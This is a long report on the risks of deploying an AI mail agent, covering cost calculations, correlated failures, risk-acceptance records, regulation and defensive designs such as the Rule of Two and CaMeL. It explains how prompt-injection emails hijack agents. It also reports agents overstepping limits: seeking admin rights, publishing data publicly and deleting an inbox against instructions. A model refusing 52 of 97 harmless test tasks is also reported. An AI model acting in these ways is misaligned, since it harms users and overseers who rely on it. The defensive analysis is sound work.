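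Irreversible harm is a further problem because money may not repair it. The company can cancel a wrongly booked meeting but cannot make a leaked medical letter private again. Srivastava holds that a small expected value never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would also rule out using human clerks, because they sometimes send letters to the wrong person. The framework's working rules are more practical. If a system could do irreversible harm, they require evidence from people other than those who build or run it, and effective safeguards outside the model. The framework is new, and Srivastava states that nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

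The formula's result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If every uncontained failure costs the company $1m and its customers another $500,000 that they never recover, the unrestricted agent is still better for the company by $152,000 a year, but only because customers bear part of the cost. Including their losses raises the cost of each uncontained failure to $1.5m, which is above the break-even point, and makes the restrictions the better choice by about $73,000 a year.

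### When every copy fails together

The example so far assumes that failures are independent, but copies of the same model share its flaws, so an email that hijacks one copy will probably hijack many others. A faulty update can also change all of them overnight.

Correlation between failures can greatly change the risk without changing the expected loss. Suppose 50 uncontained failures happen on a single day once a century, instead of one every two years. The expected number is still 0.5 a year, at an expected cost of $500,000. The chance of having any uncontained failure in a given year falls from 39% to 1%, but when the failures happen, they cost $50m.

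Running several copies of a model so that they can check one another can add little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the mistakes AI agents made on forecasting questions. Between agents running the same model, the mistakes had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The effective number of independent forecasters among n agents with correlation ρ is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, so adding nine agents produced no measurable gain.

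The same problem can undermine the restrictions in the example. The company might have reached its figure of 0.5% by taking existing safeguards that miss 5% of failures, adding a second check that misses 10%, and multiplying the two rates. Multiplying works only if the two miss failures independently. Without evidence of independence, Srivastava allows only a range for the chance that both miss a failure, from zero to the smaller of the two rates, here 5%. At 5%, the second check catches nothing that the existing safeguards miss. The company would pay $600,000 a year for it, and the net benefit would drop to $1.85m.

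A second model from another developer helps less than it would if the two models failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, cites an experiment with twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. A fixed rule in the mail server, such as a block on attachments to unknown addresses, fails for different reasons than a model does, because it does not interpret the hostile text.

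Not everyone accepts that models agree more often than independent models would. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of this excess agreement can almost disappear under a different baseline for independence. For example, two models that both miss the hardest questions look correlated if the baseline ignores difficulty, and much less so if it accounts for difficulty. This is a good objection to broad claims that all models behave alike. It matters less to the mail company, which only needs to know how often an attack that beats the agent also beats the check, and can measure that directly.

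No single deployer has a reason to solve the problem of correlated failure across organisations. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared decision rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than a mixture of less accurate rules. The mail company may be right to buy the most resistant model available, but if every other company does the same, a single successful attack works on all of them.

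Insurers normally rely on one client's bad year coinciding with another's good one. Xu and colleagues show that this breaks down when a shared failure, such as a bad model update, can hit every client at once. If the probability of such a failure in a given year is q, the variance of the average loss per client is at least q(1 − q) times the square of the difference between a client's expected loss in a year with a shared failure and in a year without one, however many clients the insurer has. For example, if a shared failure has a 1% chance of costing $50m per client, and there are no other losses, the average loss per client has an expected value of $0.5m and a standard deviation of about $5m. If 1,000 clients instead had independent $1m failures, averaging one each every two years, the expected value would be the same but the standard deviation would be only about $22,000.

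Spreading clients across AI suppliers does not make their risks fully independent, according to research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, reported in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are becoming more common in business liability policies. The mail company should therefore check its policy before assuming that anyone else will pay the $1m.

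### Accepted risk and acceptable risk

A company can work through all of this, decide to carry the risk, and still be wrong to do so. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher Behnam Taebi to distinguish accepted risks from acceptable ones. A risk is accepted when an organisation, a market or a majority goes along with it, and acceptable when there are good ethical reasons for allowing it. People may accept a risk only because they do not know about it or have no realistic alternative. Someone who writes to the mail company may not know that an agent will read the letter, so a lack of complaints is little evidence that the risk is acceptable.

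Van Lier and colleagues argue that no one can completely align autonomous robots that keep learning after their release, because people disagree about values, values change, and engineers cannot encode them in full. Some misalignment is therefore unavoidable, but that does not make it acceptable. They compare the problem to a playground, where children will fall whatever the builder does, so the builder limits the height of the fall and softens the ground.

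Under one proposal, residual risk is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to revision. A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. Judging this means considering likelihood and severity, as well as how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small harms could add up. A risk is justified if the organisation could defend it in public, which depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. The assessment must also stay open to revision because conditions change. For example, hotter summers have made some playground equipment that was once safe hot enough to burn children.

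Van Lier and colleagues leave systems based on language models to future work, so applying their test to the mail agent extends their work. None of the three conditions requires a body, but the condition on limits is harder for software to meet, because a robot can only harm people within its reach, while an attacker on another continent can trigger thousands of copies of a mail agent at once.

The unrestricted agent in the example fails this condition. Its $1m is an average cost, and nothing stops a single failure from costing $20m. The restricted agent might pass if its restrictions cap the damage, for instance by limiting how many messages it can send in an hour, but not if they only make failure less likely.

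The company isn't justified in using either version of the agent if customers unknowingly bear $500,000 of the loss from each uncontained failure. It could tell them that an agent reads their letters, offer another way to get in touch, and promise to compensate them for leaks. Compensation would shift the $500,000 to the company, so the restrictions would save the company more than they cost.

The company can satisfy the last condition on paper by setting a date to review the decision, but it may not be able to act on the review. If it has dismissed the staff who used to sort the mail, it cannot easily go back. The $15 per task should therefore include the cost of keeping that option open.

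The test thus favours the restricted agent, although the unrestricted one comes out $152,000 a year ahead on average. The test is more useful for showing what a calculation leaves out than for deciding close cases. Van Lier and colleagues require organisations to reduce risk "as far as reasonably possible" but do not say how much benefit a company must give up to do so, so two careful boards could reach different answers. Some laws also require organisations to judge whether residual risk is acceptable, and they too leave much of the standard undefined.

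### What refusing costs

Critics of this caution argue that refusing a flawed system can also do harm. Someone else has to do the work, usually more slowly, and they also make mistakes. A ban may not remove the risk if staff turn to personal accounts. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) raises a similar concern that insurers' withdrawal from AI could deprive businesses of useful systems. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because people rarely trace a late reply to the decision not to buy an AI agent, whereas the cause is obvious when an agent leaks a letter.

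A fair assessment therefore compares the agent with the people or software it replaces. Srivastava defines incremental loss, which can be negative, as the loss with the AI system minus the loss under a stated alternative. If the $15 benefit measures what the agent saves compared with clerks, the company should also subtract the losses that the clerks' mistakes would have caused from the agent's losses.

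In the invented example, suppose the clerks make a serious mistake in one task out of 10,000, twice the agent's rate. Colleagues catch 99% of these mistakes, and the costs per failure are the same as before. The clerks' 20 mistakes a year then have an expected cost of $299,000. The unrestricted agent makes half as many mistakes, but its expected loss is $248,500 higher because more of them go uncaught. The restricted agent's expected loss is about $199,000 lower than the clerks', so a company that rejected even this version on grounds of safety would choose the more harmful option. But the comparison with clerks does not help the company choose between the two versions of the agent, because it subtracts the same $299,000 from the expected loss of each.

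Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* describes an experiment to find out whether an AI coding agent could contribute usefully to a complex, heavily scrutinised software project. If reviewers accepted a smaller share of such an agent's proposed changes than of human contributors' changes, that would not mean the agent did more harm, because a rejected change takes up the reviewer's time but never reaches users. The two groups may also work on different tasks. If a team gives the agent jobs that no human would have got round to, the alternative to using the agent is leaving those jobs undone.

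The mail company can at least count its clerks' mistakes as carefully as the agent's, over the same kinds of letters. Even if the error rates are equal, the risks may differ. A fraudulent letter that deceives one clerk may not deceive the next, and a clerk who receives the same strange request 50 times in a morning will probably mention it to someone. If the letter works on the agent, it may work all 50 times. Older software is less capable but harder to manipulate in this way. A mail filter with fixed rules, for example, cannot draft a reply, so a stranger cannot trick it into sending one.

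The argument that refusing to use the agent also does harm is strongest where the clerks' record is poor, the work is urgent, and the company can limit the damage the agent could do in an hour. It is much weaker when a company uses the clerks' average error rate to excuse a loss that no clerk could cause.

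## Deciding who may accept the risk and putting it on record

If the mail company decides to keep the restricted agent, a named person has to accept the remaining risk on its behalf. A written record shows later managers what the company knew at the time and why it went ahead.

### What the record contains

The person who accepts the risk should have authority to spend as much money as the company could lose. Most companies already limit how much each manager may spend, and they can apply the same limits to risk. They should compare the limit with the stressed loss, because an average makes rare disasters look small. The restricted agent's expected loss is $99,750 a year, which a head of customer service could perhaps approve. But if a single hostile email could cost $3m, the decision should go to someone who could sign a $3m contract.

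The head of customer service also has a conflict of interest, because the agent saves that department time while a leak would harm the whole company. But a senior executive may know little about how staff use the agent. The company can address both problems by having the department write the case for accepting the risk, an independent colleague criticise it, and the executive sign it.

A short entry might look like this. The owner is fictional, and the costs and benefits follow the earlier example.

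| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System and use | Mail agent, model version of 1 December 2026. Answers customers' letters and books meetings. No other use. |
| Known flaws | Text in an email can make the agent follow a stranger's instructions. The agent sometimes takes steps that nobody requested. The supplier documents both flaws and has no complete fix. |
| Evidence | No failures in 60,000 replayed messages, so probably no more than 10 a year on similar mail. A targeted attack may do better. |
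| Safeguards | The agent can write only to known customers, at most 20 messages an hour. With the other checks, this should contain 99.5% of failures. |
| Remaining loss | Expected: about $100,000 a year. Severe case: $3m, if the agent sends 20 confidential letters to the wrong people. |
| Benefit | $2.4m a year. |
| Alternatives rejected | No restrictions: $152,000 a year better on average, but with no limit on a single loss. Clerks only: expected loss $199,000 a year higher. |
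| Reviewer's objection | Internal audit doubts the 99.5%, which assumes that two checks fail independently. |
| Owner | Ruth Adeyemi, chief operating officer, who may commit up to $5m. |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027. The agent stops sending mail unless the owner signs again. |
| Reopen at once if | The supplier changes the model, anyone gives the agent a new tool or task, a failure reaches a customer, staff catch six failures within three months, or a researcher publishes an attack that works on this product. |

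The record should include the reviewer's objection even if the owner overrules it and goes ahead, so that the owner can't later say nobody raised the problem. If internal audit is right that the second check catches nothing new, the agent's net benefit falls from $2.3m to $1.85m.

An expiry date means the agent stops unless someone renews the risk acceptance. Otherwise, the agent keeps running until somebody objects, and objecting to a useful system is unpopular. Three months is a sensible term because models can change quickly. OpenAI was describing GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and its successor by September, so a yearly review could easily miss a whole model.

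The threshold of six failures comes from the estimate of ten a year. At that rate, staff should catch two or three in a quarter, and would catch six or more by chance in only about 4% of quarters. Six failures in a quarter therefore suggests that the estimate was too low. The company should set the threshold before the agent starts work, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad quarter.

Adeyemi commits the company's money when she signs, but she can't consent for the customers whose letters might leak. *Acceptable Misalignment* describes this difference between accepted and acceptable risk, and the company can't remove it with internal paperwork.

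### How official rules handle the same decision

Several public bodies have written versions of this procedure. The most general is *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2023. The EU's AI Act requires a judgement about residual risk for high-risk systems. US federal agencies need an authorisation to operate for their information systems, and for AI they also follow memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by OMB, the White House budget office. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) for large American banks.

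| Rules | Who accepts the risk | What they must know | Who outside can see the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST framework | The organisation's leadership | The remaining risks, compared with a tolerance the organisation sets itself | Nobody, unless the organisation publishes it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider; the Act names no individual | The residual risk of each hazard and of the whole system | Regulators, on request |
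| US authorisation to operate | A senior agency official | The security and privacy controls, their test results and the weaknesses still open | Mostly auditors and other officials |
| M-25-21, high-impact AI | An accountable agency official, or the chief AI officer for a waiver | An impact assessment with an independent reviewer's comments | The public, for summaries of waivers |
| US banking guidance | Whoever the bank makes responsible | The model's limits and the results of its validation | Bank supervisors |

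NIST prescribes no risk tolerance because the right level depends on an organisation's goals, sector and legal duties. It does advise stopping where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. In less serious cases, two companies can follow NIST's framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same mail agent. NIST is revising the framework, but the changes the White House has requested concern misinformation, diversity and climate change, not risk tolerance.

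Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act is stricter. The provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't design out, and inform deployers of those that remain. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no threshold and doesn't specify to whom the risk must be acceptable, so the judgement is left to the provider, which has a commercial interest in selling the product.

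That duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed it. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, now have until 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to spell out how providers can comply. An ordinary mail agent would probably never fall under Article 9(5), but one that filtered job applications probably would.

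The American authorisation to operate is an older procedure that covers information systems in general. A senior official reads a security plan, an independent assessment and a list of unfixed weaknesses with target dates, and explicitly accepts the risk of running the system. M-25-21 adds a separate risk acceptance for AI and states that this does not replace the security acceptance.

Prompt injection falls between the two procedures. OMB counts manipulation of an AI system as a risk of using AI, but leaves out risks to the confidentiality of the data that goes into it. If an attacker hijacked a federal agency's email agent and stole the inbox, the attack would fall under one procedure and the leak mainly under the other. Each official could sign believing the other had dealt with the problem, so an agency would do well to have them read each other's files.

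M-25-21 comes closest to the mail company's record. It covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, with or without human oversight. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its purpose, expected benefit, data, costs and likely effects, and schedule reassessments. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system reviews the assessment. Their comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs.

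An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the AI or obtain a waiver. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, explicit public disclosure is an addition to the previous administration's waiver process. Intelligence agencies are exempt, as are small, time-limited pilots that the officer certifies.

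Banks now get less direction from supervisors than before. The new guidance, which replaced a 2011 text in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for them. Even for the models it covers, failing to follow the guidance does not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

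Two ideas in the guidance are still useful for agents. One is effective challenge, meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get something changed. The other applies when a bank urgently needs a model it has not finished validating. The bank should tell the people affected about the model's limits, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Under the guidance, a bank should also understand and monitor any model it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

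### What happened when agencies had to comply

US agencies had until April 2026 to apply the OMB's practices to high-impact AI or switch it off. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. Some, including NASA and the Labor Department, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

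Reclassifying a system can be legitimate, since an AI tool may play only a small part in a decision, but it also removes the need for a review and a signature. The OMB presumes that certain uses, including pre-employment screening, are high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel agency advised in August that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside this category. That depends on how much weight recruiters give the tool's output, which an agency can learn only by watching them work. If an agency decides that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact, it must at least publish a summary of its reasons.

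Waivers can also make a rule ineffective. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses, as FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires.

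The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, which on a fair reading should preserve the OMB's yearly certification and public summaries for high-impact AI. Bowman's objection is stronger for bans that go beyond the OMB's rules, because the directive itself supplies the safeguards for those. He also warned that one part of the department could use a model reviewed for one mission on another with very different effects on privacy. The words "no other use" in the mail company's entry are meant to prevent this.

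### What companies tell the public

Most private companies have no duty to publish such decisions, so outsiders have to look for evidence of them in annual reports and websites. Saeri and colleagues did this systematically for the world's 100 largest listed companies in December 2025 and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. From 13,999 search results they selected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model checked the relevant passages for 24 kinds of AI risk, and people reviewed every classification. The researchers also emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

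They estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 companies, plus or minus eight percentage points, acknowledged no AI risk, compared with 32% of the top 100. Few of these documents mentioned the flaws that matter to the mail company. Of the 100 largest companies, 15 acknowledged that attackers could exploit weaknesses in AI systems, and only two acknowledged misalignment.

Both companies were among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, hence the 15% figure. Eleven of the 13, or 85%, acknowledged discrimination. The group is small and doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which have published a good deal about misalignment, but the contrast is still too large to dismiss. Companies have learned to mention discrimination through years of lawsuits and regulation, and they have had nothing comparable for misalignment.

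Saeri and colleagues stress that a company may be acting on AI risks without saying so. A company may also acknowledge a risk without having done anything about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. A reader could learn that a company trains its staff and has an ethics board, but not whether either would stop a hijacked agent.

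The researchers want companies to report which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. They argue that this need not help attackers, because a company can admit to a weakness without describing its defences, much as American listed companies already describe how they manage cybersecurity. They also point to the UK, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they were required to report them. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because regulators have no unit for measuring misalignment as they do for carbon dioxide.

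### How much risk developers say they will tolerate

A deployer may not be able to simply adopt its supplier's risk tolerance. Several developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

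Stated risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. The best score was Meta's 22%, followed by OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%. A usable tolerance combines severity with probability, for example by allowing at most a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills more than 100 people. No framework combined the two. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't give the probability it would accept. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1bn in damage, but none for loss of control over a model. Google DeepMind said it had set no acceptance criteria for misalignment because its thresholds there were still exploratory.

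Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50% for describing how a company decides whether to release a model. The frameworks were worse at naming who answers for the risk, and only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners. OpenAI had a strong advisory committee, but the company's leadership could decide without the committee. Both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, its own release would add little risk. That may be true of each release, but if every developer reasons this way, the industry's risk tolerance drifts towards that of its least careful developer.

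These scores call for some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies promised in the documents, not what they did. They also used criteria that their co-author Siméon Campos had helped to develop. The criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to refine their methods. Still, the developers could do better without inventing anything, because a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

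The evaluation applies to the versions in force in late 2025. In 2026, Anthropic also published risk reports in which it argues for particular levels of risk. Developers revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without explanation, so a buyer should compare a supplier's current framework with the previous one. Even a perfect framework would be of limited use to the mail company, because it would cover catastrophes and not leaked letters.

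### Who pays when both sides knew

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who should deal with AI's risks. The experts put most of the responsibility on governments and the developers of general-purpose models, and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. These are opinions about who ought to act, whereas under the law the deployer is often the first to be held liable.

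The contract usually decides how the two businesses split the loss. Software suppliers commonly sell their products "as is" and cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the mail company pays $60,000 a year and a leak costs it $1m, it could recover at most 6% of its loss under such a cap. A system card that describes prompt injection also strengthens the developer's position, because the deployer can hardly claim that the developer concealed the flaw. The deployer has a better case if the developer knew of a worse flaw and left it out, or if a salesperson promised that the agent was safe.

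Large customers can bargain over these terms. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, scheduled its own purchasing rules for AI to take effect on 19 October, with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). A mid-sized company generally has to take the standard contract or find another supplier.

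A company's internal decision to accept a risk does not bind the customer whose letter leaked. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case involved an ordinary error, and a company that knew about a flaw beforehand would have an even weaker excuse.

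Under EU data protection law, if a company and its supplier are both at fault, a customer can claim the whole loss from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. The EU's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and bars suppliers from contracting out of liability to injured people. It allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but a developer can't use that defence for a flaw it has described in its own system card. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of personal data files, so a breach of privacy alone would not be enough.

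Some managers may conclude it is safer to write nothing down, since a customer's lawyer could use the risk-acceptance record in court. The mail company's figures show why they might worry. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Each year, the restrictions on the agent cost $602,250 and prevent 0.45 serious failures. If a court counted the full $1.5m that each failure costs the company and its customers, the restrictions would prevent $675,000 of harm, and leaving them out would be negligent under Hand's test. If it counted only the customers' $500,000, they would prevent $225,000, and leaving them out would not be negligent.

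Keeping no record would not help the company much, though. The developer has already published the flaw, so the company can't plausibly claim that nobody could have known. It would also have no evidence that it considered its customers and chose the restrictions for good reasons. A record is dangerous mainly to a company that wrote down a strong case for a precaution and then didn't take it.

A growing number of insurance policies exclude AI altogether, and a company can also lose its cover by failing to disclose a flaw. In the UK, a business must tell its insurer about every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, which could well include a flaw described in its supplier's system card. The mail company should therefore give its insurer the risk-acceptance record before it buys or renews the policy, and ask for written confirmation that a hijacked agent is covered.

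## Restricting what the system can read, reach and do

The compensating controls in Ruth Adeyemi's entry limit the damage a failure can do, since the company can't remove the flaws. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a strict standard for such limits in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so they recommend building each agent for one job.

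### Fewer permissions and fewer ways out

Most of the controls are older than AI. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. The mail agent has to read letters and look up orders, but it doesn't need to open the payroll or delete anything. Permissions can be fine-grained. An agent that books meetings can be allowed to see which hours are free but not the event descriptions, where a stranger could hide an instruction.

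Least privilege also limits the harm that alignment flaws can cause. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. The model tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it. If the agent's account had lacked the power to grant that role, the company would not have needed the check.

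People usually lose this protection by widening the agent's permissions whenever it gets stuck. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run.

The agent should have its own account. If it works under an employee's login, it can open everything that employee can, and the logs can't show whether the agent or the employee took an action. With a separate account, the company can give the agent narrower rights and switch it off without locking anyone out.

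An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a closed-off part of a computer that holds only the files and connections a task needs. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run its tools in separate containers. Users have to turn this on, and according to OpenClaw's documentation it is "not a perfect security boundary". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each new capability in a sandbox has to be configured, and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation. The mail agent needs a network to do its job, so a sandbox would protect the company's other systems from the agent but wouldn't protect the letters.

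To protect the letters, the company has to control where data can go. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that data can leave in almost limitless ways, and that even loading an image or offering the user a link can send it to an outsider. Allowing a short list of destinations is therefore safer than forbidding a long one. The list also helps when there is no attacker. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

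Reversible actions and backups reduce the harm from failures that other controls miss. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. If "delete" had only moved messages to a folder for 30 days, she would have lost at most an afternoon restoring them. Backups need to be out of the agent's reach, and they do not help against a leak. Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes gives staff a chance to stop it.

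### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's essay offers a quick way to tell which agents can leak data. He calls three abilities the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions in the untrusted content, collect the private data and send it to the attacker, but an agent missing any one of them can't complete the theft.

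Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session (one run that starts with an empty memory): reading untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule is broader than Willison's because it also covers sabotage. For example, an agent that can delete a customer's order but can't send anything out has Meta's third property, even though it can't be used to steal data.

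The mail agent has all three properties, and each way of removing one costs it a different job.

| Ability removed | What the agent can still do | Job lost | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading strangers' text | Answer staff and approved senders | Answering new customers | Take over an approved sender's account |
| Seeing private data | Answer questions about prices and opening hours | Anything that needs an order, a file or the diary | Have the agent send false statements in the company's name |
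| Sending mail and changing records | Sort, summarise and write drafts | Replying and booking without an employee | Plant false information in a summary or draft |

A prompt injection could make a live mail agent send customers a fraudulent payment request, even if the agent has no access to private data. Meta's claim that an injection has no meaningful impact on an agent without private data is true of its example, a test environment, but not of every agent.

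The restricted agent in Adeyemi's record breaks the rule. It can write only to known customers, but anyone can become one by placing an order. The company could fix most of this by starting a new session for each letter, opening only that customer's file, and sending the reply only to the address on file. A hostile letter could then expose only that customer's own data, and only to that customer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar limit for shop chatbots. A strict reader might say that the agent still breaks the rule, because the file is private data. The agent also could no longer check what a colleague promised in a different thread.

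Neither test deals with alignment flaws. The gym assistant took another customer off the waiting list without any hostile text prompting it to. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule doesn't solve, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

Attack success rates have fallen since Meta published the rule in October 2025, so it is probably now too strict for an agent whose worst failure is a badly booked meeting. It still makes sense for an agent that holds confidential letters, because an attacker can try many times and a leak cannot be undone.

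### Designs that keep strangers' text from steering the agent

An agent can keep more of its abilities if its designers stop untrusted text from determining its actions. In the simplest design, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss, and it follows that plan. A hostile calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't add a step or a recipient.

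In 2023, Willison proposed a stronger separation called the dual-model pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, builds on this pattern and adds labels to the data.

Suppose an employee tells a CaMeL agent to send Ms Khan the delivery date from the warehouse's latest email. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the date and sends it to Ms Khan. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels the date with its source and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels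 against the company's policy. If the email contains an order to forward the whole archive, the order has no effect because the program has no step that forwards anything, but the email can still supply a false date.

The labels matter because a fixed plan does not prevent every leak. The formal analysis *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a dual-model agent without labels, in which an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends as normal. Labels block this leak, but they do not always block subtler ones. If the program sends one of two messages depending on whether a private note reads yes or no, the recipient learns the answer even though neither message contains private text.

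Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that a personal mail assistant would lose little under these designs, because its choice of actions rarely needs to depend on untrusted text. The mail company's agent is different, since it has to work out what each customer wants. One solution is to let the quarantined model return only "refund", "meeting", "question" or "other", and to give the program a branch for each. A stranger can then choose a branch but can't add one. This is safe if every branch does only what the company would let a stranger request anyway.

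### How many tasks the protected agents complete

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the drawbacks of using CaMeL with recent models. They divided the tools in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, among teams of specialised agents. They then ran 97 tasks without attacks and tested the attacks separately.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL in each agent | Successful attacks without CaMeL |
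| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% |

Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have done so because it associated the well-known test with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with it. In a second test of 112 tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's score from 87.5% to 82.1% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.0%.

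Across these tests, the two strongest models lost between 6% and 24% of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. The mail company assumed that its restrictions would remove 20% of the agent's benefit, which is within that range. The loss from CaMeL could be higher, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies on who may receive which data, and such policies would also block some legitimate tasks.

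Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to plan before it saw the data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can take an extra step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program. Some failures are also hard to notice. When an agent could not find data for the right machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the program kept running with the wrong data.

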